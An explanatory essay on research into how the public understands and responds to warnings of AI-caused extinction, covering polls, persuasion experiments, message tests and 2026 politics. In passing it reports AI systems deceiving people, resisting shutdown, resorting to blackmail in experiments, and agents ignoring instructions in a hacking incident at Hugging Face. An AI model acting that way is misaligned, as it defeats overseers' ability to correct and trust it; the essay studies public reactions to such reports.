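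These explanations come from an unweighted sample, and people often invent reasons for opinions they hold on other grounds. For example, someone whose opinion comes from avoiding thoughts of death would probably not write that down as the reason.

### What people understand

In the autumn of 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette tested Americans' knowledge of AI as well as their opinions. It listed 16 tasks and asked whether AI could already do each one. Just under half of the respondents correctly assessed AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly assessed its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. The middle of the argument depends on these abilities, so many Americans at that time lacked the evidence for that part, whether or not they believed the conclusion.

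People who knew more about AI were also more worried. Among those who scored high on the knowledge test, 79% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of middling scorers and 48% of low scorers. This does not show that knowledge made them worried, because the test gave points for believing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, and anyone who believes this is already more likely to be frightened. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about many of the benefits. For example, 68% of them saw curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some of the gap in worry may therefore reflect people who had no firm view of AI.

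Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, described in detail how he could lose his job to self-driving trucks running day and night along a particular motorway. On the larger danger, he mentioned a film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he did not know where things would end up. A poll might record that he is concerned about both dangers, but not that he can explain only how he would lose his job.

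Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot because someone asked. Almost no poll asks respondents to say how the harm would happen. Even Quinnipiac's question about the cause stops at who or what would do it, and the Civiqs question would accept "it makes mistakes" as a complete answer. A better question might read like this:

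> Some researchers say that AI could one day cause the death of everyone on Earth. If that happened, how do you think it would most likely come about, and what would the main steps be? It's fine to say you can't think of a way.

Pollsters would ask for this explanation after the usual question about likelihood, so that trying to explain could not influence the first answer. Two people who had not seen the likelihood answers would then record who or what started the harm in each explanation, which steps it included, and whether it ended with everyone dying. Respondents who considered extinction impossible would instead describe what would prevent it. A random half of the sample could first read a short factual account of the July attack.

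The results would help to separate the four views. If people wrote longer and more complete chains after reading the account of the July incident, that would suggest a real incident helps them understand the argument as well as frightening them. If they only rated extinction as more likely, the account would have strengthened their belief without improving their understanding. If even worried and well-informed respondents couldn't explain how an AI system would get from hacking computers to causing physical harm, their chains would stop where the sceptics say the evidence runs out. Short answers would be hard to interpret, because people typing on a phone may leave out steps they could have explained, so the pollster would need to conduct longer interviews with some respondents.

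## Whether arguments, stories and fear change what people believe

Polls measure what people believe about AI risk, but not what would change their minds. To test that, several researchers have given people an argument, a story or a frightening article about AI risk and measured their beliefs afterwards. Most of these studies are small or informal, but they test some of the four views' assumptions. For example, if Trippenbach and colleagues are right, most people should reject a frightening message about extinction.

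### An hour with Nate Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

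For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. Their average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

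People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average increase was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, but two experts lowering their estimates is too few to need an explanation.

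Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. If hearing the argument for the first time raised people's estimates by 12 points for good, those who had heard it years ago should have started higher. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps people who go on reading about AI risk also come across good objections. Nobody surveyed the audience again a few weeks later, which would have helped to settle this.

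The survey also asked people only after the event how much they had known before it. People who had just heard a lot of new material may have decided that they had known little before, which would produce some of the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

These people had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. When a different team asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, the median was 5%. The study had no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk on another subject. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have felt they should agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so somebody with no stake in the result should repeat the study.

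### Single arguments on a screen

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested much shorter material on members of the American public who had not come to hear about AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four versions of the survey, with about 570 participants in total and 500 in the main version. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again.

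In the first version, each argument had counterarguments below it, and the results confused the researchers. 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Those who lowered their estimates often said they found the argument fairly compelling. A split at least this uneven between lowering and raising would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

The researchers removed the counterarguments from two later versions, and estimates then rose overall. In the main version, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If the arguments had no effect, a gap of that size between increases and decreases would still appear about 6% of the time. The average increase was only about 1.3 percentage points.

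People who hear a warning outside a survey usually hear from sceptics too, so the first version may be more realistic. Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, but Soares could answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would show whether people were reacting to the counterargument's content or just to hearing someone disagree.

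The way people gave their answers apparently made more difference than the average argument did. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked on a range. People with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to find the same spot twice. People who chose from ranges gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. The ranges included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

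One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant, whose response was even harder to interpret, rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. What people say about a message is evidently a poor guide to whether it changed their minds, which is another reason to be cautious about Engagious's dial tests.

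The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes going out of control, for example because AI gives people catastrophic tools or makes everything happen too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a second species or as agents with bad goals came next. This fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people using AI than about AI acting by itself. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in a larger survey.

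The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. This seems to count against warnings that rely on the speaker's authority, as most of the September warnings did. But another reader noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so some may have lowered their estimates because they now thought the experts were less worried than they were themselves. A speaker who quotes Hubinger's "over 10%" could reassure some listeners in the same way.

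### Fear and hope

If people avoid thinking about death, a frightening article about extinction should put them off the subject. To test this for a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posted the results online as Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

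The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. After the frightening article, 9% of people gave extinction risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, which read nothing. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people instead of 6. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

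This counts against the idea that most people cannot take in a message about extinction, and it fits the failed replications of the terror management experiments. The frightening article worked mainly by frightening people, but readers also found it less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

The results are less clear about whether tone alone makes the difference. The hopeful article described efforts to make AI safer, and learning that such efforts look promising is a good reason to think the risk is lower, whatever the reader feels. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher would have to give every group the same facts. Using several articles of each kind would also help, because with only one, an unusually well-written paragraph could account for the difference.

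All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well because it was more credible and made regulation seem more likely to work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. So someone who wants people to take the danger seriously might choose a different article from someone who wants them to support a new agency.

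The dissertation is unpublished, and its author calls it "highly imperfect". It tested many outcomes without firm predictions, so some of the significant results may be flukes. The finding about fear is less likely to be a fluke, because every measure of extinction risk showed the same order.

### One victim or many

Charities have long known that a photograph of one hungry child can raise more money than a statistic about how many children are hungry. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. The usual explanation is that a particular person provokes an immediate emotional response, while a statistic makes people think more coolly. The value people place on each life also seems to shrink as the number of lives at risk grows.

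Tabi Ward and her colleagues looked for the effect in stories about four dangers of AI: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots, and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. They wrote two versions of each story, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story each, and asked them how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading it.

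All the stories increased concern. Those about a single victim increased it more, but only by 0.06 points, which is small on any ordinary rating scale. Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, which accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

The most compelling of the four stories was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one that was invented rather than taken from news reports. This might surprise people who think only a real incident will persuade the public. But it is only one story, and it may have been more compelling because a chemical attack, real or not, is more frightening than a deepfake.

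Extinction would kill everybody, so no single victim stands out, and because it has not happened, there is no name or photograph to use. A writer could follow a nurse through the last week of a pandemic that an AI had caused, and readers would probably care about her. But her death would look much the same in a pandemic that killed a thousand people. Readers would still have to learn from a statistic that nobody survived anywhere, which is what makes the event an extinction.

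The gradual route to disempowerment might be easier to show through one person. A story could follow a man who is refused a bank loan, appeals to one office after another, and finds that no human can overrule the decision. That would convey the loss of power quite well, but not that the loss was permanent.

*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* found that people feel less distress about suffering that will happen later, and give less to a charity that helps people in the future. Asking people to imagine the suffering more vividly reduced the gap. But these experiments were about sympathy for others, and a listener who expects an AI catastrophe by 2036 would presumably also fear for themselves.

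The effect of large numbers also depends on the audience. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, people who did not consider themselves environmentalists felt less compassion as the number of victims grew, but environmentalists did not. If the same is true of AI risk, researchers who are already worried may overestimate how strongly the phrase "eight billion deaths" affects everyone else.

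Three of the four dangers in Ward's stories are present harms, and in the fourth AI is a tool for making a weapon. None of the stories was about an AI system that escaped from human control, so her results are more useful for warning the public about misuse than for explaining where an unauthorised hack might lead.

### Human-like words and loss of control

Melanie Mitchell objects to saying that AI systems "scheme" and "escape", and many critics think such words distort how the public sees AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half read a version with human-like wording, saying, for example, that nobody fully understands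 how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

The wording made little or no difference. For the questions about losing control of AI, the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The results for language models alone were somewhat uncertain, and the researchers point out that years of reading such language could have an effect that a single session does not. The articles were also ordinary explanations of the technology, and nobody has tried the experiment with two accounts of the Hugging Face incident, one saying that the agents "plotted" and the other that programs produced commands.

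Another group of 97 people read a warning instead. It combined extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, an article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which AI models had resorted to blackmail. These readers' view of AI's effect on society became less positive by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and they lost some confidence in safety testing. So the content of the text mattered much more than whether it described machines in human terms.

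The answers about loss of control are harder to interpret, because participants rated different statements before and after reading:

- **Before:** AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions; people may rely on them too much for important decisions; it may become harder to override them as they advance.
- **After:** AI systems may increasingly act in ways that nobody fully understands; future systems may do harm that people cannot control; people may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems.

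Agreement fell in every group, including the one that had read the warning, where it went from 3.21 to 3.07. It is easier to agree that AI can influence opinions than that nobody will be able to turn it off, so the fall does not mean that the warning reassured anyone.

Hou and colleagues call the change in the warning group inconclusive. But every group answered the same two sets of questions, so we can compare how far agreement fell in each. It fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warning and by about 0.35 among those who read neutral articles on language models. The warning therefore seems to have left its readers about 0.2 points more inclined to expect a loss of control than they would otherwise have been. Judging from the published p-values, this difference is a little over two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive but not firm.

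### Eight weeks of argument between experts

An article or a talk may be too short to persuade people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a much longer attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the worried participants were all experts in the field. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

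Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Some of these changes had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

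Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These are close to the disputed steps between a hack and a catastrophe, so the sceptics understood how one could lead to the other but doubted that it would.

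The worried participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would have swayed the sceptics more, which supports the view that people like them, at least, need an incident to be persuaded.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so ordinary listeners may be much easier to persuade. But Coxon's complaint was that scenarios are hard to convey, and the project did convey them. People who understand a warning may still not believe it, and many people in the polls believed this one without understanding it.

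### What the studies can and cannot show

| Study | Audience | Exposure | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people at a public talk | About an hour | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 500 Americans (main version) | One written argument | Probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment | Rose by about 1.3 points |
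| Johanna, before 2025 | 1,200 Americans | One article | Rating of extinction risk from 1 to 7 | Highest rating from 9% after the frightening article, 2% after none |
| Ward and colleagues, before 2025 | 1,794 people in three countries | One short story | Concern about AI risks | 0.06 points higher with a single victim |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026: warning | 97 Americans | 7–8 pages | How positive AI's effect on society is | Fell by 0.40 points |
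| Hou and colleagues, 2026: human-like wording | 718 Americans | 7–8 pages | Agreement that people may lose control | Differed by about 0.03 points |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | 22 forecasters and experts | Eight weeks | Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics 0.10% to 0.12%; worried group 25% to 20% |

Most of these results cannot be compared on a single scale. Three of the studies asked for a probability, but the Harvard question assumed that companies would proceed unimpeded, and the forecasters' question had a deadline of 2100. An hour with Soares moved people about five times as far as one written argument, which is plausible, but the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The comparisons within each study are more useful. Johanna's study and the one by Hou and colleagues have the best designs for this purpose, because both randomly assigned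 people to different texts.

Four of the six studies are from before 2025, when AI agents could do much less. The two from 2026 also finished before the Hugging Face attack. People who now read the argument that an AI system might ignore its instructions may already know of a case where one did. Nobody has tested how much that changes their response to the rest of the argument.

None of the studies measured whether people understood the individual steps from a hack to extinction. The closest was a reading test that Hou and colleagues used to exclude careless participants. People who had read the warning answered questions on topics including what "goal drift" means and how an AI might seek power, and 97 of 100 passed. But these were multiple-choice questions about a text they had just read, and choosing "hacking systems, gaining resources" from a list is much easier than explaining how one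 leads to the other. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, which only measures whether they thought they did.

### Conversations with chatbots

A talk or an article gives everyone the same explanation, but people doubt different steps. Someone who thinks AI only does what people tell it to do needs a different answer from someone who thinks a program cannot hurt anyone. A chatbot can ask what a person doubts and reply to that. There is good evidence that this works on another subject, conspiracy theories. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that in experiments with more than 2,000 people, talking to a chatbot weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%, and the change lasted at least two months.

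Most of the drop in belief seems to come from facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of such a chatbot. One was not instructed to persuade people but gave them relevant facts and counterarguments, and belief still fell by about 12 points. Telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them did not clearly weaken the effect, and neither did halving the length of the conversation. Only the version without facts reduced belief noticeably less. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a more human-like tone made no measurable difference, which fits what Hou's team found about written articles.

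Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards was as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, and people rated the misleading chatbot more highly. The standard version had much the same effect, though telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people. So if a chatbot raised people's estimates of the risk of extinction, that would not show that its argument was sound or that people had learned to judge such arguments for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports in its title that people's beliefs can improve without that skill.

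*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) describes a chatbot built to argue that AI could kill everyone. MikhailSamin says it grew out of conversations with people such as Uber drivers and parliamentary staff, in which he tried to work out from their questions what information they were missing. The chatbot asks users how helpful it was, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings averaged 4.46 out of 10, with a median of 5, and one of the zeros came from someone who was already convinced. Only users who chose to respond are included, and there was no control group.

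The blogger titotal tried the chatbot and found that it cited a 69% figure and a quotation that were not in the paper it named. MikhailSamin replied that the chatbot sometimes invents links and figures, but that most conversations are about the arguments, not surveys. That defence is weak if facts are what persuade people, and a user who finds one false citation has good reason to doubt everything else the chatbot says.

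The conspiracy experiments also suggest that such a chatbot would struggle with questions about the future. Most conspiracy theories are about past events, so there are records to cite. If a user thinks AI systems never act without orders, the chatbot can describe what happened at Hugging Face and experiments in which models resisted being switched off. But if the user asked how an AI system would go from there to killing everyone, the chatbot would have few facts and would have to rely on the same speculation as everyone else.

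## Whether talk of extinction leads people to act or displaces other concerns

People who come to think the risk is higher may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction can move voters to act. Other critics think such talk does harm by drawing attention away from the damage that AI already causes.

### The message test of October 2025

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

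Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from rating every message highly, which they could do if asked for marks out of ten.

Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose like this:

| Message | Times chosen as best | Times chosen as worst | Score |
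| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1)/10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1)/10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5)/10 = −0.4 |

A message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided by the number of times they saw it. A score of zero means people chose it as best and worst equally often. Pollsters often fit a statistical model instead, but the idea is the same. In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, which was enough to detect fairly small differences.

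Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

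### What a last place shows

In the example above, the four scores add up to zero. They always will if every message appears equally often, because each time people pick a best message, they also pick a worst one. So some theme has to come last, even if all of them would persuade people to act.

If the four messages would lead 12, 11, 10 and 9 listeners in every hundred to sign a petition, and people's choices reflected this, extinction would come last. It would also come last if the numbers were 12, 3, 1 and 0. The difference matters to a campaigner, but the researchers could not have measured it without a group that saw no message. Their conclusion that such abstract risks "fail to mobilize" the public therefore goes further than their data. The test is better evidence for the narrower claim that a speaker with time for only one message should probably choose jobs or children.

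An average score can also hide a committed minority. In the example, one person in ten still found the extinction message the most compelling. Movements don't need most people to join. A march of 100,000 people would be a big event in the United States but would involve fewer than one adult in 2,500.

People were also only predicting what would move them. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most action. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with that attitude might pick the message about jobs every time and then take a course rather than write to a senator.

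An organisation with a large mailing list could test this properly by sending the same petition to 100,000 people, with an opening about jobs for a random half and about extinction for the rest, and counting the signatures. If 600 people signed one version and 500 the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time.

Each theme also had just three messages, so one bad message could lower its average, as happened with mental health. People disliked one of its messages, a very short story about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. The researchers conclude that the theme matters more than the way a message presents it, but they tested only three extinction messages. The result for weapons is interesting because an AI-assisted attack could also kill an enormous number of people.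 Perhaps listeners reject a catastrophe less readily when they know what would cause the deaths, although the researchers suspect that the news about global security helped.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking by the psychological barriers described earlier, but the test didn't measure people's reasons for their choices. The results would look the same if people had found the extinction messages vague or untrue.

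The researchers are also campaigners. The Seismic Foundation has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Their campaigning doesn't obviously bias them against extinction messages, since they fear extinction themselves, but they were already recommending messages about jobs and children on other grounds, and they present the test as validating that advice. The test also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Engagious groups suggest that hearing about the attack may make later talk of catastrophe more believable, so the extinction messages might do better today.

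### The claim that extinction is a distraction

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

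Some critics suspect that the distraction is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls a 1953 meeting of American cigarette executives. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more research rather than dispute the findings directly. He argues that AI companies protect themselves from regulation differently, by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

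All these critics assume that attention to one danger leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether that is true of ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

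In each experiment, three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, and a control group read nothing. The first group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

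Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its seriousness, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment asked about all three.

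The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
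| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

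The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the last seven changes should have been negative, but six were positive. Most of these were too small to distinguish from zero, so they don't show that talk of extinction makes people *more* worried about bias or job losses.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed significance after the adjustment. A critic could reasonably cite this fall, because the distraction claim predicts it. But in the third experiment, where more people answered the same question, there was a slight rise. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance and would not matter much if it were real.

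Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, even if they had read five about the end of humanity.

### What the experiments leave open

These results are strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about deepfakes. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was careful to say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

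However, people could rate both dangers highly without choosing between them. A parliamentary committee that uses its only free afternoon to discuss superintelligence cannot also use it to discuss chatbots and children. People also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, this would mean that people consider a catastrophe for humanity no more significant than biased software. It seems more likely that such a scale is a poor measure of what people would put first.

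The results in the table compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so they don't measure what happens when an article about extinction takes the place of one about job losses on a newspaper's front page. Readers who never see the article about job losses may worry less about jobs than they would have, even though the article about extinction did nothing to reassure them. To estimate this effect, one would compare the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms.

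The experiments also did not involve legislators, editors or lobbyists. Kayser-Bril's accusation is about what companies gain in negotiations over regulation, and it could be true even if every voter remained as worried about present harms as before. A researcher could study this by counting parliamentary hearings and news articles in the months before and after September 2026, and checking whether those on children, jobs and bias became rarer as those on superintelligence became more common. The count would not prove what caused a change, but a steady number of hearings on present harms would weaken the critics' case.

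### Where AI ranks among public issues

Trippenbach and colleagues want to raise the salience of AI, meaning how important people consider it relative to other issues. They argue that when salience is low, lobbyists and officials have more influence on policy than voters do. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

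People can be concerned about AI without considering it a top issue. The Institute for Family Studies found that 36% of US voters saw AI as "a big threat", the most negative of four descriptions. That is six times the share who put AI among their two most important issues in the June 2026 poll described earlier. The two polls used different samples, but a gap of that size is not surprising, because most people could name several big threats and have only one vote.

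Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in March, but found that its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue the firm tracked. The ranking also used MaxDiff, so it has the same limitation as the message test. Americans considered 29 issues more important than AI, but the ranking doesn't measure how important they considered AI.

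The midterm elections of November 2026 came two months after Coxon's thread. CNN's exit pollsters asked voters for their top concern, but AI was evidently not among the options. According to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39% named the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, which adds up to 100%. The poll therefore can't show whether the thread made AI a higher priority for voters, or how many would have chosen it, though the pollsters presumably did not expect many to.

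AI did affect the elections through data centres, the buildings full of computers it runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, and that big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

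This supports the view that people act on dangers close to home. It also counts somewhat against the distraction claim, since a month of headlines about extinction did not stop candidates from campaigning on a present concern. But although jobs and children were the best of the six themes in the message test for mobilising people, the test did not include data centres, and a year later candidates were winning elections on that subject. Opposition to data centres is also an imperfect measure of concern about AI. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, but a person could object to its effect on the local environment without having any opinion about AI.

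### Bills, petitions and marches in the autumn of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that it would be hard to build a popular movement specifically around catastrophic risks, and that trying might even backfire. The following autumn there were bills to ban superintelligence, several petitions, and marches in multiple cities, which looks like evidence that the prediction was wrong.

The bills are weaker evidence than they appear, because neither can have been a response to the public reaction to Coxon's thread. In the week before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned.

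Extinction warnings may still have helped to produce them. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says his organisation, ControlAI, had spent months sharing a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties. He also credits Coxon with alerting lawmakers around the world. Miotti campaigns for a ban and has an interest in saying the campaign is working, but Sobel's bill did have support from several parties. If the warnings influenced legislators directly, they could affect policy without first mobilising the public. But passing a bill is much harder than introducing one, and Trippenbach and colleagues think public pressure matters at that later stage. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late November Sanders was still asking Congress to act.

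Some of the petitions were a direct response to the warnings. On 10 September a woman named Courtney started one on Resistbot, writing that she was "horrified to read today" that researchers at Anthropic saw a risk of human extinction. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* shows 645 signatures. A second petition there, which says that superhuman AI "will kill us all", has 133. These people acted after hearing about extinction, but they were few.

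The more ambitious petitions mix extinction with other subjects. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by YouTube creators, warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity. It also covers scams, deepfakes, artists who compete with copies of themselves, and children growing up with algorithms that no parent chose. The creators have a combined total of over 300 million subscriptions, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts neither signatures nor unique people. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* has a goal of a million signatures and combines human control of AI with the protection of work, dignity and creativity. If either petition succeeds, it will be hard to know which subject persuaded people to sign.

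By 6 October, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. That is nearly twice as many people as signed the two Resistbot petitions together, although the public is much larger than the AI industry. Trippenbach and colleagues expected something like this, because they think people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to respond to talk of extinction by acting. A simpler explanation is that the employees understand the argument better, or that they have more influence over the outcome and know it.

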